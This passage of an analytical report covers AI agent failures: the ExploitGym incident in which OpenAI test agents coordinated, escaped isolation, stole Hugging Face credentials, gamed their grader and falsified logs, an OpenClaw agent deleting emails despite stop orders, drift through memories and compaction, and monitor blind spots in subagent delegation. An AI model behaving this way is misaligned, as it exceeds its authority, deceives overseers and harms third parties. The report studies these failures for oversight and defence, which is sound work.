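| Expressing too much confidence | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
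| Exposing information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Passing a check but missing the point | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Agreeing with the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

The two rankings were almost uncorrelated across all 23 types. Memory was also unreliable. When the researchers asked for an example before showing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure of this kind.

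Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. They rated bypassing a security control as the most serious, at an average of 4.24 out of 5. These ratings are partly guesswork, since only 187 of the 365 came from people who had experienced the failure. Those people tended to rate it as less serious and easier to notice, perhaps because they had learned to cope with it, or because people can only remember failures they noticed. The survey was also small, and 45% of the participants worked in software engineering.

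The study does offer some support for training agents to stop sooner. On average, participants rated the severity of unnecessary requests for permission at 1.93 and that of stopping before the task was complete at 2.35. They would apparently tolerate a good deal of excess caution to avoid a security breach, although people who are asked for permission too often may stop reading the requests.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

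In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and it worked with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

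Many of the tasks had no valid solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

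Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and copied some private data and code. Most were looking for information about the program that would score their work. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they expected the program to check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

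The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that they were outside their assignment. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for any attempt to alert a human and found none. Only three to six agents had considered it.

People had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access, when earlier agents were already doing both. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the main intrusion took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident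 on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the incident the next day.

METR concluded that the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour, because impossible tasks pushed them to search widely for ways to cheat and large budgets let some of them continue for days. OpenAI identified four patterns in the behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. It also found gaps in its safeguards, including that its monitors of written reasoning did not cover these tests.

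The incident doesn't fit neatly under any of Anthropic's four causes. Most agents were still trying to pass their tasks, which resembles overreach, but some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. One agent hesitated because its next step was unauthorised, then proceeded after another agent messaged it to go ahead. That is closer to following planted instructions, except that no human attacker had written the message.

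METR's investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential material from their report. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI had responded. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of the transcripts, and could check only part of its work. Agents had also falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases METR found were small tests.

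Smaller incidents are more common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

### Were the agents or the developer to blame?

Press coverage, such as Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, often presented the agents as having escaped control. On this reading, their autonomy caused the breach. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and many continued after recognising that the attack was outside their task. The few that refused worked under much the same conditions, so the conditions alone did not determine what each agent did.

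Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that this account obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. OpenAI gave the agents considerable freedom and resumed the tests after earlier warnings. Singh compares this with the decisions before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, when managers repeatedly judged technical problems acceptable. Repairing the failed service seemed to justify restarting the tests, although nobody had worked out what the agents' behaviour meant for the test as a whole.

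OpenAI's later experiments favour Singh's reading. When the company added the instructions and harness from its public products, the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results and don't establish that the tendency disappears, but they show that a developer can greatly change how an agent responds to the same obstacle.

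OpenAI was also partly responsible for the agents' persistence, because its training had rewarded similar behaviour. A company that buys an agent can limit its permissions, write clearer instructions and monitor its actions, but has no say in how the developer trained the model to deal with obstacles.

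## How an agent's behaviour changes after deployment

A company can write careful instructions for an agent and test it thoroughly, and still find a few months later that it behaves differently. Change control for conventional software is designed for behaviour that changes only when somebody edits the software. An agent's behaviour can also change because of text it has read, notes it has kept or a new model the provider has installed.

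Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour after deployment that nobody decided on, either within one long run or over months of use. It persists or grows, unlike the ordinary variation between runs of an unchanged agent. It is also separate from people's tendency to loosen an agent's permissions over time, though the two can happen together. Drift can come from a context window that fills up, summaries that drop instructions, stored memories, skills the agent writes for itself, or model updates.

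### A context window that fills up

Suppose a manager starts a long session by telling the quarterly-report agent never to email clients. The rule stays in the prompt, but each pass through the loop adds query results, drafts and error messages, until the rule is one line in hundreds of pages. The model bases its next step on all of this text, so the rule may now influence it less. The agent then emails a client to check a figure, even though the rule still applies.

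An agent can neglect a rule that is still in its context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from deletion, where a summary removes the rule, and cites research in which prohibitions became less effective as conversations grew longer. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier systems on long coding sessions and found that they broke formatting rules and produced inflated outputs.

A full context window doesn't explain every breakdown. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test called Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to the context window filling up.

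The content of the earlier text also matters. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while other messages pressed them to favour low-emission companies. Drift was roughly the share of the budget invested in stocks that did not serve the assigned goal. Each model completed ten runs of 30 steps, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

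The researchers then gave the other models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched on, usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with an environmental one after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A supervisor who corrects an agent's instructions partway through a run therefore can't assume the correction has taken effect. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the effect of an inherited history differed in a simulated emergency room, so the results are a poor guide to how often current agents drift.

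### Summaries that drop instructions

Compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, tends to keep whatever seems useful for the task. A rule that the agent has always obeyed leaves little trace in the work, so it is easy to leave out. If the summary omits the rule, the model chooses its next step from text that doesn't include it.

In February 2026, an AI agent seems to have lost an instruction from Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to an email account and told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted on Simon Willison's weblog). This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and Yue wrote that its size triggered compaction, in which the agent summarises earlier context to save space, and that the agent lost the instruction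 in the process.

Yue's screenshots show a message at 6:00 pm asking the agent what it was doing, then "Do not do that" at 6:01 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, with a comment to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* quotes Yue's description of running to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb".

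The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them. Both rely on Yue's account, as does the explanation that compaction caused the failure. Losing an instruction during compaction would explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it ignored new messages telling it to stop. The small inbox was a poor test because it never grew large enough to trigger compaction.

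*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an almost identical sequence. A user asks for suggestions and tells the agent not to act yet. The summary produced during compaction leaves out that instruction and gives the task as deleting promotional emails, so when the user says to continue, the agent deletes ten.

Developers who judge compaction by task scores may not notice that it can lose users' instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that scores barely changed when models with million-token windows were forced to compact at between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. But in records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reopen a code file it has forgotten, but a rule the user mentioned in passing may exist only in the conversation.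 On one benchmark, these losses became more frequent as the number of compactions grew.

### Stored memories

What an agent saves to memory during one task can affect how it handles later ones. For example, a customer-service agent gives a refund, receives a high rating and saves a note about it. When another customer complains, the harness retrieves the note and the model offers a refund the customer hasn't asked for. Even if the note is accurate, the agent has learned to please customers at the company's expense.

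In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues ran this scenario for 100 rounds with Qwen2.5-72B, testing the agent on ten questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

Researchers gave seven models hand-written memories that pointed towards a bad shortcut, in 40 cases covering sales, service, medicine and finance. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the memories. Because the memories were chosen to mislead, the figure shows how strongly models can rely on past experience, not how often real agents learn something harmful.

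Ordinary work can also make an agent less safe. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B draw lessons from three rounds of software tasks, then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated household every 20 steps as they gathered memories from only harmless tasks. The success rate of attacks rose sharply and then stayed high, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

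### Skills and code the agent writes

Some agents save a procedure or a small program after a task so they can reuse it. This can change what an agent is able to do as well as what it tends to do. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a helper function to send email directly, bypassing the company's controlled email tool. They add that most agents in companies cannot yet run code without restrictions.

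A saved tool can also be safe for one job and unsafe for the next. In 25 tests by Shao and colleagues, an agent first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, for which it might write a tool. It then received a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive containing a file path designed to overwrite a system file. Another AI model judged that 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong across the eight models tested. In about half of those cases the saved tool was faulty, and in the rest the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Inspecting a tool when the agent saves it would therefore miss many problems.

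The tests don't establish that reusing saved skills makes agents less safe than writing new code each time, since models also write insecure code from scratch. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) points out that existing safety tests score a skill file or prompt as supplied, without checking whether a skill the agent saved becomes unsafe on a later task.

A change in an agent's procedure can look harmless and still have side effects. Shao and colleagues used software to improve a coding agent's workflow automatically. The selected version generated three answers and combined them. With this workflow, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step favoured detailed answers, including harmful ones.

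### Model updates by the provider

Most companies access a model over the internet by specifying its name. If the provider assigns that name to a newer version, the agent runs on a different model even though the company's code and instructions haven't changed. The agent may then follow the same instruction more literally, ask fewer questions or use a different tool more often.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate of reliability for groups of agents and states that a model upgrade invalidates it. The paper also lists a change by the provider as a possible source of error in its experiment, which lasted about four hours. An agent in daily use is exposed to such changes for months.

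If an update gives an agent a new model but keeps the old one's memories or an unfinished session, the new model may continue the old behaviour, as some models did in the stock-trading experiment.

### Which changes leave a record

Ordinary change control starts when somebody proposes a change, and several of the changes above never enter that process:

| Source of the change | What changes | Record | Would ordinary change control catch it? |
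|---|---|---|---|
| Full context window | The text competing with the instructions | The log of the run | No |
| Summary | The history available to the model | The summary, if the harness keeps it in readable form | No |
| Memory | Notes that the agent can retrieve | A new or edited entry | Only if the company reviews entries as it reviews code |
| Skills and code | Procedures and programs the agent can use | A new or edited file | Yes, if the agent must submit the file for review |
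| Provider update | The model's weights or the software that runs it | A version name or release note, if the provider publishes one | Yes, if the company chooses when to switch; otherwise often no |

A record of a change helps only if its reader can predict the change's effect. An engineer who sees an edited spending limit can work out which payments it will allow. A stored note that a refund led to a high rating is harder to assess, because its effect depends on which later requests bring it back into the prompt and how the model interprets it.

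### How earlier software adapted itself

Software that changes its own behaviour is older than language models. Engineers have long built such self-adaptive systems around a loop called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge). An online shop's software, for example, might monitor how quickly pages load. If the average load time exceeds two seconds, the software compares possible remedies, plans to add a server and then adds it. The shared knowledge includes the two-second target and a rule that the shop may run between two and ten servers.

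The shop's behaviour varies from hour to hour, but its designers have specified in advance what may vary, within what limits and why. Testers can try all nine permitted numbers of servers. If the software adds an eleventh server, they know it is faulty.

Agents also observe, plan and act, but usually without such a declaration. Nobody lists which lessons a memory may contain or how a lesson may alter later decisions. There may be no measured target that triggers a change and no separate component that decides whether to accept it. The agent may also be able to rewrite the notes and procedures that guide it, whereas the shop's software cannot raise its own limit of ten servers.

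*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate layer for supervising agents that control robots. The layer monitors each action, checks it against policies that people can inspect, and plans a recovery if something goes wrong. In 1,000 simulated trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, it reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. The layer limits what a changed agent can do, but it doesn't prevent the agent from learning something undesirable.

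### The Drift Bounds Theorem

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tries to put a mathematical limit on drift. The agent works under a "contract", which consists of corrective actions and a set of rules that software can check at every step. A drift score from 0 to 1 combines the share of rules the agent is breaking with how much its recent mix of actions differs from the mix in an approved reference session.

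The theorem assumes that drift follows this equation:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts without correction, and γ is the strength of the correction. The correction, γD, grows in proportion to the drift. The last term adds random fluctuations of size σ.

Without the fluctuations, drift stops changing when the two forces balance (α = γD), so its equilibrium is D* = α/γ. If α is 0.02 per turn and γ is 0.1, drift settles at 0.2. With the fluctuations, it varies around 0.2 with a variance of σ²/2γ, and the chance that it exceeds this average by more than η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²). If σ is 0.02, drift is above 0.3 no more than about 8% of the time.

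Bhardwaj emphasises the condition that the correction rate γ exceeds the natural drift rate α, which keeps average drift below 1. The drift score cannot exceed 1 by definition, so meeting this condition alone gives little assurance. Holding average drift at 0.1 requires a correction rate ten times the natural drift rate.

The mathematics is standard, and the conclusion follows if the equation describes the agent. *Drift No More?* (2025) offers some support for an equilibrium. It found that drift in conversations levelled off instead of growing without limit, and that reminding the model of its goal lowered that level.

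Bhardwaj's own experiments are less convincing. Four models gave financial advice in 12-turn sessions, with 30 sessions per model under a contract. The equation predicts that drift starting below its equilibrium will rise fastest at first and then level off. Instead, GPT-5.2's drift score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and doubled to 0.169 by the twelfth. The other models also drifted more in the second half. Bhardwaj considers this consistent with the theorem because the scores remained low, but the sessions ended too early to tell whether they would level off.

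The experiment had no drift scores for agents without contracts, so it cannot show how much the contracts helped. In a separate test with six-turn sessions, removing the corrective actions left average drift unchanged for all four models, although under the theorem weaker correction should eventually produce more drift. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge in the later paper that none of its experiments estimates α, γ or σ. *Agent Drift* (2026), which Bhardwaj cites as evidence of measurable drift, can't provide these values for real agents either, because its estimate that drift appears after a median of 73 interactions comes from a simulation.

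Deployed agents also violate the theorem's assumptions. The theorem treats α, γ and σ as constants, but a new model could suddenly change all three. It allows only small, continuous fluctuations, but the refund agent's safety collapsed after one misleading success. It also assumes that correction works, but Mistral Large 3 recovered in only 17% of cases. By default, Bhardwaj's software only reports a broken soft rule, and the company must supply the correction. Without correction, γ is zero and the equation has no equilibrium.

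The score is also reliable only while the reference session remains a good example. If the company's work changes, an agent that adapts properly may appear to drift. The theorem is therefore most useful for a single session with a fixed model, stable memory and corrections the company has tested, and it provides no guarantee for an agent that learns over several months.

### What the remedies cost

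Keeping an agent on one model version, where the provider allows it, prevents unexpected updates and lets the company test a new version before switching. It also postpones improvements. In the stock-trading experiment, for example, the newer models resisted pressure better than GPT-4o-mini. Providers eventually retire old versions, and even with a fixed model, an agent's behaviour can still drift as its context, summaries and memories change.

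Memory review can catch a false or plainly dangerous note, but it reduces the speed that makes learning useful. A quicker option is to tell the agent to treat memories as references and make its own decision. When Shao and colleagues did this, the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. They also recommend scanning a tool's code before the agent saves it and checking it again when the agent reuses it in a new setting, though they did not test this.

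Repeated tests can reveal a change in an agent's behaviour, whatever the cause. Regression testing checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work, and *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts it to agents that vary from run to run. It runs the agent several times and passes it only if the lower end of the estimated range for its success rate is above a set threshold. The tests must use the deployed agent's accumulated memory and include runs long enough to trigger compaction, since a fresh copy may behave well even when the deployed agent doesn't.

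The expense of testing limits how often a company can retest an agent. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 runs without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If an agent saves a note after every task, retesting it after each note would take about 300 runs per task. A company will have to test at intervals instead, so a sudden change may go unnoticed until the next round.

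Resetting an agent removes drift that comes from accumulated text or memory, but it also removes what the agent has learned about the work, and it does not undo actions such as deleting an email. Even compaction can lose useful information. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes coding agents using extra time and tokens to rediscover what an aggressive summary had discarded. Returning an agent to an earlier state, instead of an empty one, requires saved versions of its memory, skills and settings. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise lists deployment history and a means of rollback among the records needed before a safety fix to a model's weights can serve as a recovery point.

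Standing rules should survive both resets and summaries. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes extracting them from the conversation and storing them separately, so they don't depend on the summary. This reduces the agent's usefulness only slightly, but the extraction software has to recognise when a casual remark is a rule. For the quarterly report, the company could keep the rules in a file that the agent cannot edit, have the harness insert them after every compaction, and start each quarter with a tested copy of the agent and a short, reviewed memory. The agent would forget some useful habits between quarters, but it probably doesn't need many for a report it prepares four times a year.

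## Several agents working together and tracing a failure through them

A company can split a large task among several agents. For the quarterly report, an orchestrator might assign one agent to collect the sales figures and another to research competitors, then combine their results. Developers call the agents that receive these jobs subagents. Subagents can work in parallel, and each starts with a nearly empty context window. A supervisor must then follow several execution paths instead of one, as well as the messages between the agents.

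### What gets lost at a handover

In a typical design, the orchestrator delegates by making a tool call that contains a written instruction. The harness starts a subagent with that instruction as its prompt. When the subagent finishes, the harness returns its final message to the orchestrator as the result of the tool call.

Information can disappear when the orchestrator briefs a subagent and when the subagent reports back. If the manager said at the start that one customer's figures are confidential, the subagent knows this only if the orchestrator repeats it. A subagent that estimated a missing figure may report the number without saying that it is an estimate. Compaction carries a similar risk, because there too a model decides which parts of a longer history to pass on.

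*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor agent that needed to log in to a service through a phone agent. The phone agent didn't explain the required username format, and the supervisor didn't ask about it. The supervisor gave up after several failed attempts. Mitchell and colleagues warn that exchanges between planning, executing and evaluating agents can obscure critical information before any person sees an output.

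### Unauthorised tasks that look authorised

When one agent hands a task to another, the handover can also hide that the user never asked for it. In Claude Code, the orchestrator's instruction appears to the subagent as the user's message, so "tasks look fully authorized", as Anthropic puts it.

Suppose the manager asks for sales by region, and the orchestrator decides to compare them with staff costs. It tells a subagent to export the payroll table. The manager never requested payroll data, but the only request in the subagent's context is to export it. A monitor that compares the subagent's actions with the messages from its user, in this case the orchestrator, will find that they match.

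Claude Code therefore checks a delegation as it is made, while the manager's own words are still available for comparison. A classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action, can block the delegation.

The classifier checks again when the subagent returns its results, because a subagent with a legitimate task may have read a web page containing planted instructions. This time it reviews everything the subagent did. If it finds a problem, the harness adds a security warning to the results but still passes them to the orchestrator. This preserves useful work after a false alarm, but it relies on the orchestrator to heed the warning. The check also cannot undo anything the subagent has already done, although the classifier reviews the subagent's riskier actions individually as it works.

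Longer chains of delegation are probably harder to check. If the subagent delegates part of its job to another agent, the second check uses the orchestrator's instruction as the "user's message" for comparison. If that instruction departed slightly from the manager's request but passed the first check, the departure could become part of the standard for the second.

### When every agent keeps its own rules

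Authorising each task correctly is still not enough. Banks that advise companies on takeovers often trade shares as well, and they keep an information barrier between the two businesses so that confidential deals don't influence trading. Kaptein and colleagues imagine an agent on each side of this barrier. With some details filled in, their example runs as follows:

1. The advisory agent opens the file on a planned takeover, which it has permission to read.
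2. It asks the trading agent to summarise recent activity in the target company's shares. It has permission to delegate such tasks.
3. The trading agent queries its own records, which it also has permission to do, and replies.
4. The advisory agent now holds the confidential deal data together with related information from the trading side.

Neither agent broke a rule, but together they breached the bank's barrier. Access permissions would not prevent this because each step is allowed. The trading agent's log shows only a routine request from the other agent, not that the other agent had just read a takeover file. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that the bank needs to see both agents' paths and apply such rules across the organisation.

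Information may leak in the other direction too. The request reveals that someone on the advisory side is interested in the target company, and if the trading agent saves a note about it, the note could affect later trades. The bank could forbid all messages between the two agents, which would stop this breach but also block legitimate questions. Someone would still have to identify every pair of agents that needs separating.

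*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) divides the effects of interaction between agents into two kinds. Agents can make one another's existing failures more or less common, and they can produce new failures that none would have alone. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) adds that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, so checks on individual agents can't replace checks on the whole system.

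### How multi-agent systems fail

Cemri and colleagues provide the most widely used classification of these failures. They examined 1,642 traces, or records of runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 types of failure in three categories:

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating completed steps, not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Not asking for clarification, acting against the agent's own stated reasoning |
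| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking the result badly or not at all |

The most common type of failure was repeating completed steps, at 15.7%. Withholding information, as the phone agent did, accounted for less than 1%. This suggests that poor handovers are a smaller problem than badly designed roles and stopping rules. However, a language model labelled the full set of traces, and it may have undercounted withheld information because a repeated step is easier to notice than a fact nobody mentioned. The classification also covers only tasks that went wrong, so it would probably miss a breach like the bank's, in which both agents complete their work.

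The frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks. They used models from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 380 newer runs, of which 220 failed. The failure rates were 61% for Magentic-One and 58% for Captain-Agent, both multi-agent systems, and 52% for SWE-Agent, a single agent with tools. SWE-Agent worked on software and the other two mostly on general research questions, so the comparison doesn't show that using one agent is safer.

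Adding agents to review the work doesn't necessarily help. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one case, the agents at the end of a chain gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, the agents criticised one another's estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. These two cases don't establish how often either problem occurs.

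Many failures also go unnoticed when they happen. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any error message. Three other AI models, given a run's final answer and the correct one, sometimes disagreed about what kind of failure had occurred. An investigator also needs a record of the steps that led to the final answer.

### What a trace records

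Chen and colleagues' traces are unusually thorough. For each run, the traces record the task, the system's design and code, and every agent's prompts and tools. For each step, they record which agent acted, all the text it received and what it produced. If the agent used a tool, they also record the tool's name, the arguments, the result and whether the call succeeded.

Many companies already trace conventional software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that developers have adapted for agents. It divides a run into spans, each of which covers one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, and records its parent, the operation that started it. An engineer who finds that the payroll table was exported can follow the parent links from the database query to the subagent, and from there to the orchestrator's decision to delegate.

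A trace is better at showing what happened than why. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of agents that had to count the films appearing in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the system answered five instead of six. An investigator can find the mistake by comparing the table with the agent's list, but nothing in these steps explains why the model misread the table.

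Mitchell and colleagues say it can be impossible in practice to answer questions such as why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan. The agent's written reasoning may offer clues, but it doesn't always reflect what led to the action.

Investigators also want to know whether the run would have succeeded if a particular step had gone differently, but a trace describes only the run that took place. An engineer can correct the step and restart the system from there, but the agents may take a different path for unrelated reasons. When Chen and colleagues let an AI investigator rerun parts of the failed tasks, it identified the step that caused the failure in 33.3% of cases, compared with 30.3% when it had only the traces.

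### How well people and models find the failing step

Human experts don't always agree on where a run went wrong. In Chen and colleagues' study, annotators first worked independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step went wrong, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled uncertain cases by discussion.

Tracing a failure is difficult partly because someone has to decide which step counts as the failing one. Suppose a subagent reports a false sales figure at step 5, and a checking agent fails to notice it at step 9. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed, which is step 5. Chen and colleagues look for the moment when failure became inevitable, which would be step 9 because the checking agent was responsible for catching the error. A developer might need to fix both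 agents.

The work is also slow. Patronus AI's *Introducing TRAIL* reports that its annotators needed an average of 110 minutes per trace. At that rate, a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day and investigates 1% of them would need about 18 hours of expert work every day.

Researchers have therefore tried giving the job to language models. The main test is Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed multi-agent runs. When it appeared in 2025, the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on short runs, averaging nine steps, and longer ones, averaging 29:

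| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

These scores are well above guessing, but even the best models usually chose the wrong step in long runs. Small differences between models mean little, because the percentages are consistent with samples of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If those are the sample sizes, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 differ by a single run on the last measure.

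Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of seven small open models. The classifier generally found the failing step more often than the model's own answers did. For one Qwen model, it was right on 48% of short runs, compared with 14% for the best prompting method. They conclude that models contain information about the failure that doesn't appear in their answers. That is plausible, but the classifier learned from labelled examples that the prompted model didn't have, so the classifier may partly have learned where errors tend to occur in this benchmark.

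A better procedure can improve failure tracing without a better model. Deng and colleagues' method first maps which steps used information from earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards through this map. With GLM-5.2, it correctly identified the agent responsible for the failure in 72.3% of the Who&When runs and the step responsible in 52.7%. The same model identified the step in only 17.9% of runs when given the whole run and asked directly.

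The choice of benchmark makes an even larger difference. On 300 text runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues' method found the right step in 80.3% of cases, and the direct question alone found it in 69.7%. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the makers of Who&When Pro started with successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept those that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore much more certain than if a person had judged it afterwards. But a single inserted error may be easier to spot than the mistakes agents make on their own, so the method would probably do worse on a company's real failures.

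High scores for locating errors can also reflect where the errors are. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined runs in which agents often failed by leaving something out. An omission has no obvious location, and the labels tended to mark the point where the agent gave up. On one set of retail tasks, a rule that always named the last step as the error was right 96% of the time.

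Investigators trace failures more accurately when they can see what each agent received as well as what it produced. With outputs only, Chen and colleagues' AI investigator identified the agent responsible in 54% of cases and the step responsible in 17%. With the full trace, those figures rose to 66% and 30%. In these tests the investigator also had the correct answer to the task, which a company often won't have. Without the answer, the full-trace figures fell to 59% and 26%.

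Real runs may contain several errors, and *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find them all, using 148 traces with 841 labelled errors. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on a measure that requires both the location and the type of error to be right. Much of the problem seems to have been the length of the traces, which average more than 200,000 tokens. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* judges each span of a trace separately and reports scores on this measure up to 12.5 times those of the strongest earlier methods. The same model was several times better at locating errors this way than when it read the whole trace at once.

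For now, a company could use these tools to decide which steps an engineer should read first. They are too unreliable to settle who was responsible, especially when the agents belong to different organisations.

### Traces that cross between organisations

All of this depends on someone having the whole trace. A company's orchestrator may use a model from one provider, a subagent that runs on another provider's model, and a search service from a third. Each organisation has records of its own part.

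Even a model provider may not know which of its own records belong together. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says the company cannot reliably link separate requests from its customers' software into one agent session, though it can do so for its own product, Claude Code. For customers' agents, its researchers studied 998,481 tool calls one at a time. They could not reconstruct longer sequences of actions or tell whether an agent's financial trades were real or simulated. A provider in this position might see ordinary requests from the bank's two agents and have no way to connect them.

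One proposal is to give each agent an identifier that accompanies its requests, so that different organisations can recognise the same agent in their records. Anthropic cites a 2024 assessment by Chan and colleagues of how identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs could make agents more visible. An agent's identifier would help establish who is responsible for it. To link their records of a single run, organisations need only a shared number for that run. OpenTelemetry already lets one program pass such a number to the next, but if any organisation drops it, later records can't be linked to earlier ones.

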